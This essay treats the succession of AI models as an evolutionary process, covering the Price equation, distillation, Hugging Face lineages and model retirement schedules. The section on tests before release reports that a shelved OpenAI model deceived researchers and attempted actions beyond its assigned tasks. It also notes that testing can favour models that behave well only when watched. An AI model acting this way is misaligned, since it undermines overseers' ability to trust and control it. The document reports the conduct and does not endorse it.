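# Evolutionary selection among AI systems: how models are replaced, what they pass on, and what persists

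## What evolution by selection requires, and how AI models succeed one another

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, adjusted during training. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now release new models every few months. They also withdraw old models, continue training others, and use text written by one model to train the next. The relationships between these models resemble a family tree, in which some branches spread and others end.

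Biologists define selection as a change in how common traits are, caused by differences in fitness. A trait is any property that can be compared across members of a population, such as height in people or a habit of speech in AI models. Fitness is how much a member contributes to the next generation. For a model, this contribution may be copies, descendants, or the computing resources its successors receive. If AI models change by selection, their traits depend partly on which models leave successors, not only on what their developers meant to build.

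### Variation, heredity and differences in fitness

The conditions for evolution by selection that most people cite come from *The Units of Selection*, by the American geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970). Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: the individuals in a population vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations. While these hold, the population will change. The principles do not mention genes, and Lewontin pointed out that the population would evolve whether the likeness between parent and offspring came from Mendelian inheritance or from culture.

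One of Lewontin's biological examples is a test-tube experiment by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues. They mixed a copying enzyme with the four building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme copied it with occasional mistakes, one of which produced a mutant that resisted a chemical that slows copying. With that chemical in the tube, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on its environment.

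Darwin used words as a cultural example of natural selection, and he meant the term literally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), he took from the linguist Max Müller the idea that words and grammatical forms compete within a language, and that the shorter, easier ones keep displacing the others. Speakers differ in the forms they use, learners pick up forms from those around them, and some forms get repeated more than others.

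Lewontin's third principle, that fitness must be heritable, is stronger than necessary. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a population in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, but in the next generation everyone has the same number of offspring. The population has become taller even though fitness is not heritable. Only the trait must be heritable, which is consistent with Lewontin's own later wording (variation, heredity, differential fitness). Offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the parents' generation.

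Godfrey-Smith's account of evolution by selection can apply to AI even though developers design the variation on purpose and people choose which systems survive. Variation need not be random, and the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in biology. But when variation already tends in a useful direction, selection may explain less of the result. *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of the AI Safety Book textbook, applies Lewontin's conditions to AI development and predicts that it will meet all of them, since AI systems differ, later systems retain some traits of earlier ones, and developers more often copy those that seem useful. That is probably right, but the conditions are easy to meet, and a population can meet them even when selection explains very little of how it changes.

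Two of Godfrey-Smith's harder cases are common among AI models. In the first, a disease kills more of one type than of another, and nothing reproduces. Godfrey-Smith leans towards calling this culling a part of evolution by natural selection, though not enough on its own. George Price, a theorist who wanted one definition for every kind of selection, used the term more broadly. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written around 1971 and published after Price's death, treats even picking seven apples out of twelve as selection, with each rejected apple contributing zero to the later set. A company that withdraws two of its five models and trains nothing new has therefore selected among them in Price's sense, but evolution in the fuller sense also requires the remaining models to leave successors.

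In the other case, the types differ in how fast they reproduce. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring by splitting in two, but type A splits every day and type B every second day. A takes over because it grows by a factor of 2 a day, against about 1.41 for B. AI models also differ in generation length. A developer that releases successors twice as often can fill the population with its own line, even if none of its models has more successors than a rival's.

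### Replicators and vehicles

In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins (1976) proposed that all life evolves by the differential survival of replicating entities, and that the gene is the one that happens to prevail on this planet. He later defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A vehicle carries replicators, and its interactions with the world affect how many copies of them there will be.

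In biology the gene is the replicator and the organism is the vehicle. When an animal dies, its gene sequences continue in its young. No particular piece of DNA lasts long either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains that in cell division a gene loses half its substance at each replication. On Dawkins's account, the information endures. The cultural counterpart of the gene is the meme, Dawkins's word for a unit of imitation, and its vehicles are brains. The copy of "Auld Lang Syne" in Dawkins's head will last a lifetime and the one in a printed songbook not much longer, but he expected there to be copies of the tune for centuries.

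Dawkins listed longevity, fecundity and copying-fidelity as the qualities of a successful replicator. He admitted to being on "shaky ground" about the copying-fidelity of memes, because people alter ideas as they pass them on. Researchers who study culture have since largely given up on memes, and few believe that cultural replicators are widespread. The case for cultural evolution does not depend on replicators, because Lewontin's conditions require only resemblance between parent and offspring. Replication is the special case in which the copy is nearly perfect.

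An AI model fits Dawkins's scheme of replicators and vehicles in two distinct ways. In the first, the replicator is the file of weights, which computers copy almost perfectly, and its vehicle is the running system that answers users. In the second, the replicator is a learned behaviour, such as a turn of phrase, and whole models are among its vehicles, much as brains are the vehicles of a tune. How accurately a behaviour is copied has to be measured.

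### The life of a model

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, starts as random numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across a large collection of web pages, books and computer code, and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further, first on examples of good answers. The model then produces answers itself, and the developer changes the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings come from people, other models, or automatic checks such as whether a piece of code runs.

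To release a model, the developer copies its weights onto servers, where many identical copies serve users at once, or publishes them for anyone to download. Using the model ordinarily does not change its weights, but the text of a conversation may end up on the web or in the developer's records, and from there in the training data of a later model.

A developer may retrain a model, which means training it further from its existing weights. If a model is one fixed set of weights, retraining makes a new model with the old one as its parent, even if the product name stays the same. The developer may instead use distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This passes on behaviour without copying any weights. The developer may also start again from random weights and carry over only data, methods and design. A developer retires a model by withdrawing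 it from service, usually putting a replacement in its place. The retired model's weights can still be stored indefinitely, and if they are public, other people can keep running the model on their own machines.

Models are copied exactly at release, so variation comes from training. When a developer retrains a model and builds on the new weights, the descendants also inherit what the model learned in retraining. Biologists call the inheritance of traits acquired during a parent's life Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and it plays at most a small part in animal evolution.

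Traits can also come from outside the family. Human genes pass only from parent to child, which is called vertical transmission. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Evolution* distinguishes this from horizontal transmission, in which people learn from peers of their own generation, and oblique transmission, in which they learn from elders other than their parents. Dawkins discusses the saddleback, a New Zealand bird whose young males inherit their genes from their parents but learn their songs from neighbouring males. Occasionally a male makes a mistake while imitating a song, which creates a new song that younger birds learn.

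Generations of AI models do not line up, so it matters little whether a model gets a trait from a peer or an elder. It is more useful to distinguish traits that come from within a model's lineage from those that come from outside it. A lineage is a model together with everything descended from it through copied weights, distillation or design. A trait moves vertically when a developer's next model gets it from the last one, and horizontally when one company's model acquires it from the outputs of another's. Distillation can therefore be either, and when a student takes nearly everything from another company's model, whether the two share a lineage is a matter of judgement.

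Horizontal transmission produces faster cultural change than vertical transmission, and it can spread traits that vertical transmission would eliminate. The standard human example is the fall in family size in Italy, which the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman studied. If daughters had learned family size only from their mothers, large families would have stayed the norm, since women who had many children would have had more daughters to teach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that women learned to have small families from peers and from other women of their mothers' generation, so small families spread even though the women who had them left fewer descendants.

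### What it means for a model to persist

"Older models persist" can mean that a model is still in service, that its lineage continues, or that a learned behaviour survives. Evidence for one of these may not be evidence for the others.

A model persists in service for as long as somebody runs it, even if it never reproduces. Research on culture describes a parallel case, in which a cook makes some recipes again and again and drops others after one attempt. The favourites persist without anyone else having to learn them. Similarly, a bank that keeps an old model running because its software depends on it preserves that model, which may never have a descendant.

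A lineage persists as long as any descendant exists, even if it no longer resembles the founder. Dawkins notes that about twenty generations of English speakers connect Geoffrey Chaucer with the present, and that each could talk to the generations next to it, yet Chaucer could not hold a conversation with a modern Englishman. Enough rounds of retraining could likewise leave a family of models with little resemblance to its first member, even if each model resembled the one before it.

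A behaviour persists as long as some model shows it, whatever that model's ancestry. Suppose a company's chatbot habitually ends its answers with a proverb, and users post thousands of those answers online. The company then withdraws the model and builds its next one without the old weights, outputs or design, so the first model's lineage ends. A second company collects the posted answers among billions of other pages of training data, and its new model starts ending answers with proverbs. The habit has outlasted the first chatbot and its lineage, although that chatbot's outputs make up far too little of the new training data for it to count as the new model's parent.

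### The Price equation

To find out how much of a change is due to selection, one has to separate it from whatever happens to a trait on the way from parent to successor. George Price found an exact way to do this. In the notation of Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, it reads

$$\Delta\bar z \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} \;+\; \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

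Here $z$ is the level of a trait in each member of the population, and $w$ is that member's fitness. A bar marks an average. $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its successors. The left side is the change in the population's mean from one generation to the next. On the right, the covariance is the selection term, which is positive when members with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. The transmission term is the average change between parent and successor, in which parents with more successors count more. The mean therefore changes because some types leave more successors than others and because successors differ from their parents.

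Take two models with equal shares of a population. The trait might be how readily they agree with the user.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Share before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trait level | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Fitness | 1 | 3 |
| Share of the next generation | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Successors' trait level after retraining | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The mean trait level starts at 0.4 and mean fitness is 2. The covariance between fitness and trait is the average of their product, 1.0, minus the product of their averages, 0.8, which leaves 0.2. Dividing by mean fitness gives a selection term of +0.1. If successors were exactly like their parents, the mean would rise to 0.5. If developers instead retrain every successor in a way that lowers the trait by 0.15, the transmission term is −0.15 and the total change is −0.05. Mean agreeableness then falls to 0.35, even though the more agreeable model has three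 times as many successors as the other.

A reduction of 0.10 would have exactly cancelled the effect of selection. The change in the mean also depends on which model's successors the developers retrain. Because the second model's line makes up three quarters of the new generation, the same cut of 0.15 lowers the mean by about 0.11 if applied only to that line, but by less than 0.04 if applied only to the first model's line.

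The evolutionary theorist George Williams would count something as a gene only if selection acts on it several times faster than it changes on its own. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, builds on that idea by directly comparing the effect of selection with the change that occurs in transmission. In the example, the ratio of selection to transmission is two to three, so transmission dominates. Frank also describes the classic case of a harmful gene variant that mutation keeps producing at a rate $\mu$ while selection removes it with strength $s$. The variant settles at a frequency of $\mu/s$. With a mutation rate of one in a thousand and a disadvantage of ten per cent, it stays in one per cent of the population indefinitely. A fault that training keeps re-creating could persist among AI models in the same way, even if developers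 select against it in every generation.

For AI the transmission term could be very large. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) derives the same equation and points out that biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an advanced AI that designs its own successor might produce something with little in common with itself in a single generation. The idea that evolution raises fitness depends on this term being zero. If the trait is fitness itself and successors are identical to their parents, mean fitness rises by its variance divided by its mean, which can never be negative. In the example, it would rise from 2 to 2.5. This increase is no longer guaranteed when successors differ from their parents.

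Some theorists think the equation explains nothing. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield call it the equivalent of a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues liken it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. Frank agrees that it is a tautology, in the sense that it restates total change in another form, but replies that much useful mathematics does the same. For AI models, the equation cannot predict whether retraining will outweigh selection, because someone has to supply the fitnesses and the changes in transmission, but it does show which quantities to measure.

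It also covers only one step at a time. If the two lines in the example kept their threefold difference in fitness and their gap of 0.4 in the trait, selection would add 0.10 to the mean in the first generation, 0.06 in the second and less than 0.03 in the third. The effect would shrink because the second line would soon make up nearly the whole population, leaving little variation to select from. Retraining isn't limited in this way, because developers can change every successor by the same amount each time, even when only one lineage is left.

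## What AI models inherit from earlier models

Applying the Price equation to AI models requires identifying each model's parents and deciding which properties to compare. This is usually simple for animals, but a developer may build an AI model from one company's weights, train it on answers from three other models, and use a training method that another developer published. The model has one parent if only weights count as inheritance, four if training data also counts, and five if training methods count too.

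### What selection acts on

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) argues that training corresponds to an organism's development, and that the many small adjustments to a model's weights should not be counted as generations. On this account, selection acts on whole trained models and their lineages. A model reproduces when a developer retrains it, distils it or uses it to build the next generation, and its mutations are changes in architecture, training data or training method.

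The inherited trait in this framework is an encoding, meaning the set of situations that a model treats as different when it predicts text. If a model's predictions are the same whether or not the brackets in a computer program match up, its encoding lacks that distinction, and its descendants may lack it too. Dalla Riva gives four conditions under which a population of models is Darwinian:

- Descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture, a training recipe or a dataset.
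- Lineages differ in their encodings because of changes they have inherited.
- The better a lineage performs in deployment, the more likely developers are to copy it, keep it or build on it.
- Performance in deployment depends on the whole model, across all the tasks that matter.

The requirement about whole-model performance goes beyond Lewontin's principles and makes the model the unit of selection. If developers copied only a successful model's method of filtering training data, that method would spread independently of the rest of the model, and the method would be the unit of selection.

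Predicting where selection leads requires stronger assumptions. A model's fitness must depend on its own performance and not on which rivals exist, developers must choose parents in proportion to fitness, and the tasks must stay roughly the same. Dalla Riva considers these assumptions more plausible in small laboratory populations than in commercial markets. That seems right, since a model may stop being worth building on within months if a competitor releases a better one.

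One of the laboratory populations consisted of tiny models trained on Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. The inherited trait was a setting in the training recipe, the share of the training code that kept its brackets. Models trained on code without any brackets could not tell valid code from scrambled code, and this ability grew as the share rose. Selection worked as the theory predicts. Dalla Riva chose parents by this ability for 25 generations, and the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89.

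Other researchers define the individual or the inherited material differently. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) defines an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a large model counts as several individuals. Individuals that share a policy, such as those from one model family or training recipe, form a lineage. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats the configuration of a model or an agent as the inherited material. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), each child model starts with an exact copy of its parent's beliefs, and mutation replaces some of them.

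Different ways of counting AI models can give different answers about the same event. If a company runs an existing model on ten times as many servers, the model's population grows tenfold when measured by computing power, but there is still only one model, and it has no new descendants.

The candidates also differ in how they pass from one model to the next. Weights are the closest counterpart of genes, but a developer that starts each model from random numbers passes on none. Developers can reuse a dataset unchanged, even across companies, though two models trained on it may behave differently. They can also reuse a recipe with entirely new weights, and anyone can copy one from a published paper. A persona, the character a chatbot presents to users, is tied even less closely to a particular model. A developer can train the same persona into models that share no weights, and a single model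 can take on many personas.

It usually makes sense to treat whole models as the unit, as Dalla Riva does, because developers release, build on and retire whole models. Traits then pass between models through weights, data and recipes, and a persona is a bundle of traits. But a family tree of models will miss the history of a dataset or recipe that spreads independently of any one family.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

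The largest public record of descent among AI models is on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models there. Uploaders can name a model's parent and state how they made the new model from it. They can retrain the parent (called fine-tuning), store its weights at lower precision to save memory, add a small set of extra weights called an adapter, or merge it with another model. Laufer and colleagues joined these links into family trees. One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite had eighteen children, only two of which had children of their own. Some models in other trees are nearly 40 generations from the original model.

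Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the text that accompanies each model. A model's metadata are a short structured record of details such as its licence, languages and task, and about two thirds of models also have a model card, a free-form description. The researchers counted the terms in each model's metadata, gave more weight to rare terms, and calculated how closely the counts for two models matched. The general pattern held when they repeated the comparison with unweighted counts, with letter-by-letter differences and with the model cards. For this part of the work they followed only retraining links, so each model had at most one parent.

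Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, and resemblance fell with the number of generations between them. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If models changed at random from one generation to the next, siblings would resemble their parent more than each other, because each would move away from the parent in its own direction.

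A simple calculation shows what the sibling result requires. Let $m$ be the chance that a child differs from its parent in some entry of the metadata, and suppose that every child that changes adopts the same new value. A child then matches its parent with probability $1-m$. If siblings change independently, the chance that two of them match is

$$(1-m)^2 + m^2$$

which exceeds $1-m$ only when $m$ is greater than one half. At a rate of 0.6, siblings match 52% of the time and a parent and child only 40%. So changes must be frequent as well as directed, which is also what Laufer and colleagues conclude. Yet licences changed on only 15% of the links and tasks on 23%. Unless those changes are concentrated in particular families, other entries must be responsible for most of the effect. Some of it may come from record-keeping, since a retrained model's metadata include a tag that names its parent.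 Siblings share that tag and the parent lacks it.

Individual traits drift in consistent directions. Laufer and colleagues ordered the twenty most common licences so that 84% of changes between them follow that order. Restrictive company-written licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, come mostly near the start, and permissive or share-alike licences come near the end. Gemma's licence requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement, but its descendants most often switch to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which have no such requirement. Language support narrows from many languages to a few, usually including English. Documentation also shrinks. A parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and around 30% of derived models have cards that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated".

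Laufer and colleagues interpret these trends as responses to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. But they measured the average change from parent to child across all links, counting each parent once per child. This average is the transmission term of the Price equation. Selection for permissive licences would mean that models with such licences leave more descendants, but licences could become more permissive even if every model had the same number of descendants.

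The records also do not show that models inherit behaviour. Uploaders write the metadata, so someone could relabel an unchanged copy of a multilingual model as English-only. The copy would appear to be a mutant, although it would behave exactly like its parent. Retraining could also change a model's behaviour completely without changing its listed licence, language or task. The trees are also incomplete because they contain only the links that uploaders declared. For example, two sizes of the same Alibaba Qwen model count as separate families because each is listed as a base model.

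### Founder effects

In biology, a founder effect is the lasting influence of the few individuals that start a new population. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) looks for one in the same Hugging Face data by tracking which models are vision-language models, meaning that their listed task combines images with text. This trait is a better guide to what a model can do than its licence is.

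Retraining rarely produced a vision-language model from a text-only parent. Of 22,928 retrained models whose parent only generated text, 50 (0.218%) were vision-language models. When the parent was already a vision-language model, 65.9% of the retrained children were too. As a result, 94.5% of all retrained vision-language models came from vision-language parents and 4.7% from text-only ones. A few founding models accounted for much of the growth. Donut, a document-reading model from the Korean company Naver, was the parent in 28.2% of the links between vision-language models, and the top three parents together accounted for 48.9%. This concentration was greatest early on and fell as more founding models appeared.

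Ordinary retraining doesn't change the kinds of input and output a model handles, so a developer has to attach an image-processing component to a text model and train the two together before it can handle images. Developers rarely do this, but once they have, retraining easily passes the new ability on to later models. The need for this extra step explains why the major model families acquired vision at such different times. The delay between a family's first text model and its first vision-language model ranged from about one month for Gemma to about 26 months for GLM, a Chinese family.

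About 60% of vision-language models have no recorded parent. Cebrian treats them as new roots but warns that missing records inflate the number. Many such models reuse the weights of a text model, so some apparent founders have unlisted ancestors. Donut's many descendants also don't show that it was better than its rivals, because a founder that arrives early has little competition and its line can become common for that reason alone.

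### Tracing descent that nobody recorded

When the records are missing, researchers can look for ancestry in how models behave. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 305 models the same 600 prompts from six standard tests. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, joined the lists for each model, and compressed the result into a much shorter list, which they call the model's DNA. The closer two models' DNA, the more alike their answers. This DNA measures behaviour, so it is more like an animal's visible traits than its genes.

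To test the method, Wu and colleagues took 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs that they assumed were unrelated. They trained a classifier on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It was right 92% to 93% of the time, depending on how they converted the answers into numbers. An earlier method called PhyloLM, which compares the probabilities of the words that models produce, was 74% accurate, and assuming that models from the same organisation are related gave 59%. Wu and colleagues' method also helps with incomplete records. The model cards of Vicuna and Orca 2 list Llama as an ancestor without giving the version, but the two models' positions among the others suggest which versions those were.

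These figures probably overstate how well the method would do on a disputed case. Each test used only about 33 pairs, and two models picked at random usually have so little in common that they are easy to tell from relatives. Unrelated models that had learned from much the same data would be harder to tell from relatives. Similarity also doesn't show which of two models came first, or whether both descend from a third. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in what models state about their own identity and for similarities in their responses. They found signs of heavy distillation in most well-known models, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as exceptions. Their method has the same difficulty, because similar responses could come from a common teacher or from the same web pages.

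It is easier to identify a teacher if an earlier version of the student is available. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect text from each candidate teacher and measure how predictable it is to the student and to the earlier version. For a text $y$ by teacher $T$, the score is

$$\text{score}(T) = \ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

where $\ell_S$ is the student's average prediction error on each fragment of the text and $\ell_R$ is the earlier version's. The true teacher should be the one whose text has become more predictable by the largest amount. Without the earlier version, the comparison tends to favour teachers whose writing is easy for any model to predict.

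Rawat and colleagues tested the method on 19 students they had distilled themselves, with four candidate teachers. They also tested it on seven public models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with ten candidates. The method picked the right teacher for all 26. In a further test, it identified the teacher after a student had trained on only 32 of the teacher's outputs. But it never identified R1 when the researchers hid R1's written-out reasoning and used only its final answers. This is a serious limitation because many companies now hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

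Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher is much harder than choosing among them. To do this, Rawat and colleagues had to set a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the runner-up. The resulting decisions were right in 82.9% of cases for new students of the teachers used to set the threshold, but in 60.5% for new teachers, where guessing would give 50%. The method also assumes a single teacher, but many models have several.

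Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, show how many contributors a modern model can have. Their system, ModSleuth, uses an AI agent to read the papers, model cards and code for a release and list every model and dataset it depended on. The agent then does the same for each of those. They ran ModSleuth on four releases with unusually full public documentation: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the research institute Ai2, Nemotron 3 Super from Nvidia, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. It found 1,060 dependencies that passed a check against the cited evidence, more than three times as many as the best general-purpose AI system they tried. One chain links DR Tulu to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. DR Tulu's training data included outputs from a research tool that used Claude by default to generate its answers.

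Adhikesaven and colleagues combined the searches and found 1,654 dependencies. Only 28 involved reusing another model's weights, while 350 involved generating, filtering, rewriting or otherwise processing training data. Between 75% and 82% of each release's dependencies came from outside the organisation that made it. A family tree based only on weights would therefore omit most of the influences on these models, including most of those from other organisations.

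However, the number of dependencies is a poor guide to their importance. A model may get nearly all its abilities from the model whose weights it started from, while a model that helped remove duplicates from its training data may have had no lasting effect on it. ModSleuth can find only the dependencies that developers have disclosed, and nobody has a complete list to compare with its own, so the share it misses is unknown. The evidence for the dependencies it lists was checked by an AI model.

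### How far the comparison with organisms holds

The heredity condition is that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble a random model. Open models that share weights meet it easily. Wu and colleagues found that retraining a Llama model on 10,000 mathematics problems shifted its measured behaviour but left the overall pattern recognisable. Distilled students also meet the condition, at least in the sense that they become better at predicting their teacher's text. The evidence is weaker for models that a company trains from random weights, whose only links to their predecessors are data and methods. Models from one developer tend to behave alike, but outsiders rarely know what the leading commercial models inherited from earlier ones.

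Having several parents changes how heredity works, even where it is strong. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares merging models to sexual reproduction. Developers often merge models by averaging their weights, which resembles blending inheritance, the pre-Mendelian idea that offspring are a mixture of their parents. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that blending would halve a rare advantage at every cross until it disappeared. Genes are not diluted this way because a child inherits each one whole or not at all. But when developers average $N$ models, a change that only one of them carries shrinks to $1/N$ of its size.

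Whether this dilution matters depends on the task. Gilestro merged three small models, each retrained on a different kind of puzzle or arithmetic. On easy tasks, the merged model scored 0.65 overall, against 0.59 for the best parent. On harder tasks, a merged version of a larger model only equalled the best parent, at 0.41, while sending each question to the right unmerged specialist scored 0.50.

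Merging in every generation was much worse. Gilestro followed three lineages of a small language model for six generations, with each generation learning a new skill. Lineages that always merged with a contemporary ended with an average accuracy of 0.27, compared with about 0.80 for those that never merged. Those that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 0.66. A developer can merge a model with any ancestor whose weights are still in storage. Few organisms can mate with an ancestor from several generations back, although plants come close when old seeds germinate.

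Biologists can divide the credit for an animal between its two parents because it gets about half of its genes from each. No such rule exists for a model that took its weights from one source, its training examples from five others and its data filtering from a seventh. Researchers have to decide how much of the model to attribute to each source before they can calculate a lineage's fitness, and different decisions could change which lineage appears fitter.

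Another problem is that directed change can make unrelated models look related. In Gilestro's lineages, each child started from what its parent had learned and added to it, as Lamarck thought animals did. Dalla Riva argues that such changes need not upset the theory, because engineers who fix observed failures without changing the goal only speed up the search for it. But if all developers alter their models in the same way, for example by retraining them on the same popular dataset, the models will become more alike whatever their ancestry.

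Biologists face a similar difficulty when relatives grow up in the same home, and they study adopted children to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. The equivalent experiment for AI would be to retrain models from different families on identical data and measure how much the families still differ.

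## How models are replaced, and why some older ones stay in use

A model can pass on its traits only if somebody builds on it, and the company that developed it makes most of the decisions that affect whether anyone does. The company tests the model before release, chooses whether to make it the default for users or leave it as an option, and decides when to stop running it. Customers influence these decisions through what they use, pay for and complain about.

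### Tests before release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers who had tested the model inside the company raised the concerns (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). It reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive the researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI rejected it for this conduct even though it would have been a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

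Tests at this stage cover a wide range of behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers harmful requests, attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules, false statements, deception of users, obedience to restrictions, and how easily people can monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI also looked for signs that the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Developers can reject a model only for behaviour that appears during testing, so testing selects for models that behave well generally, but also for models that behave well only when tested.

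Developers can also respond to a failed test by retraining the model until it passes. In the Price equation, discarding a candidate is selection, while retraining it is a change in transmission. Outsiders rarely learn which happened, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement in released models comes from selection.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not hold back the rest of its generation. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* gives release dates of 29 September for GPT-6.1 Sol, 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra and 17 November for GPT-6.2 Astra. The shelved model may have influenced its successors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats use inside the company as a separate stage before public release. A model at that stage can write code or training data for later models. If OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra from the shelved model's weights, then a model the public never used has a descendant in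 service.

### Defaults and service lives

Many users never choose which model they use. In ChatGPT, OpenAI sets the default model, so users who haven't picked another move to the new one when the default changes. Businesses mostly use models through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. That software usually specifies a particular model, so a business keeps using the old one until the developer shuts it down, unless it switches sooner.

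OpenAI sometimes withdraws a model from ChatGPT and from its API at different times. It released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and withdrew it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but will keep it in the API until 1 April 2027. That is about four months in ChatGPT and more than sixteen in the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the API first, in July 2025, but paying ChatGPT users could still select it until 27 June 2026, the date set in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

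The following API service lives run from each version's date to its shutdown. They come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI's current list of shutdowns and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Model | Version | Shutdown | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | March 2026 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (late version) | November 2023 | September 2026 | 35 |
| GPT-4o (second version) | August 2024 | January 2027, planned | 29 |
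| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026, planned | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |

Models now stay in service for less time. The eleven Claude models that Anthropic released from 2024 onwards and has since retired lasted between 12 and 25 months, with a median of 14. None of those released in 2025 lasted more than 14 months. For its newest models, Anthropic sets the earliest retirement date at one year after release.

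These figures measure how long customers could use a model, regardless of how many did. The history of the first GPT-4 tells us a little more about use. From January 2024, OpenAI offered it only to existing customers. GPT-4o, which OpenAI recommended as its replacement, came out that May, but the old model stayed in service for another 22 months. When OpenAI set a shutdown date, it cited "declining usage" for the whole group of models it was closing. Some customers had evidently kept using old models long after better ones appeared, though OpenAI did not publish how many.

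OpenAI (2026) provides the clearest figure for consumers. It announced in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that most use had moved to GPT-5.2. By then GPT-4o had been out for 20 months and GPT-5 for almost six. The figure understates how many people preferred the old model, because GPT-4o was available only to paying subscribers, who had to select it, and most people use ChatGPT without paying. With hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people.

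### The cost of keeping a model

A large model has to be loaded into the memory of many chips before it can answer anyone. If few people use it, those chips sit idle much of the time when they could be serving a popular model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models, and that it has to retire old ones to make new ones available. Whether a model stays available therefore depends partly on what else the company wants to run.

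One reader of the LessWrong version of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* doubted that the cost is so high. The reader expected that most of the expense came from serving millions of users, and that running a model once a month would therefore take negligible computing power. The reader also asked how OpenAI managed to keep about a hundred models in its API. Starting a model only on request would save chips, but staff would still have to keep it working with current software, and that part of the cost does not fall when the model is used less.

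Developers have other reasons for retiring models. OpenAI wanted to "improve reliability and simplify model selection" when it announced a round of shutdowns for 2026 in a *Deprecation notice* to customers. vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost* adds that an old model may reproduce copyrighted text or lack current safeguards, and that a company can look bad if its customers insist on keeping an inferior product. These pressures favour models that are cheap to run per user, cause few legal or public relations problems, and are similar enough to the company's current products that they need no separate upkeep.

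How long customers can use a model can depend on how they access it. Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's Claude models on their own cloud platforms and set their own retirement dates there. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated computing capacity so that they can keep using a model after its shutdown.

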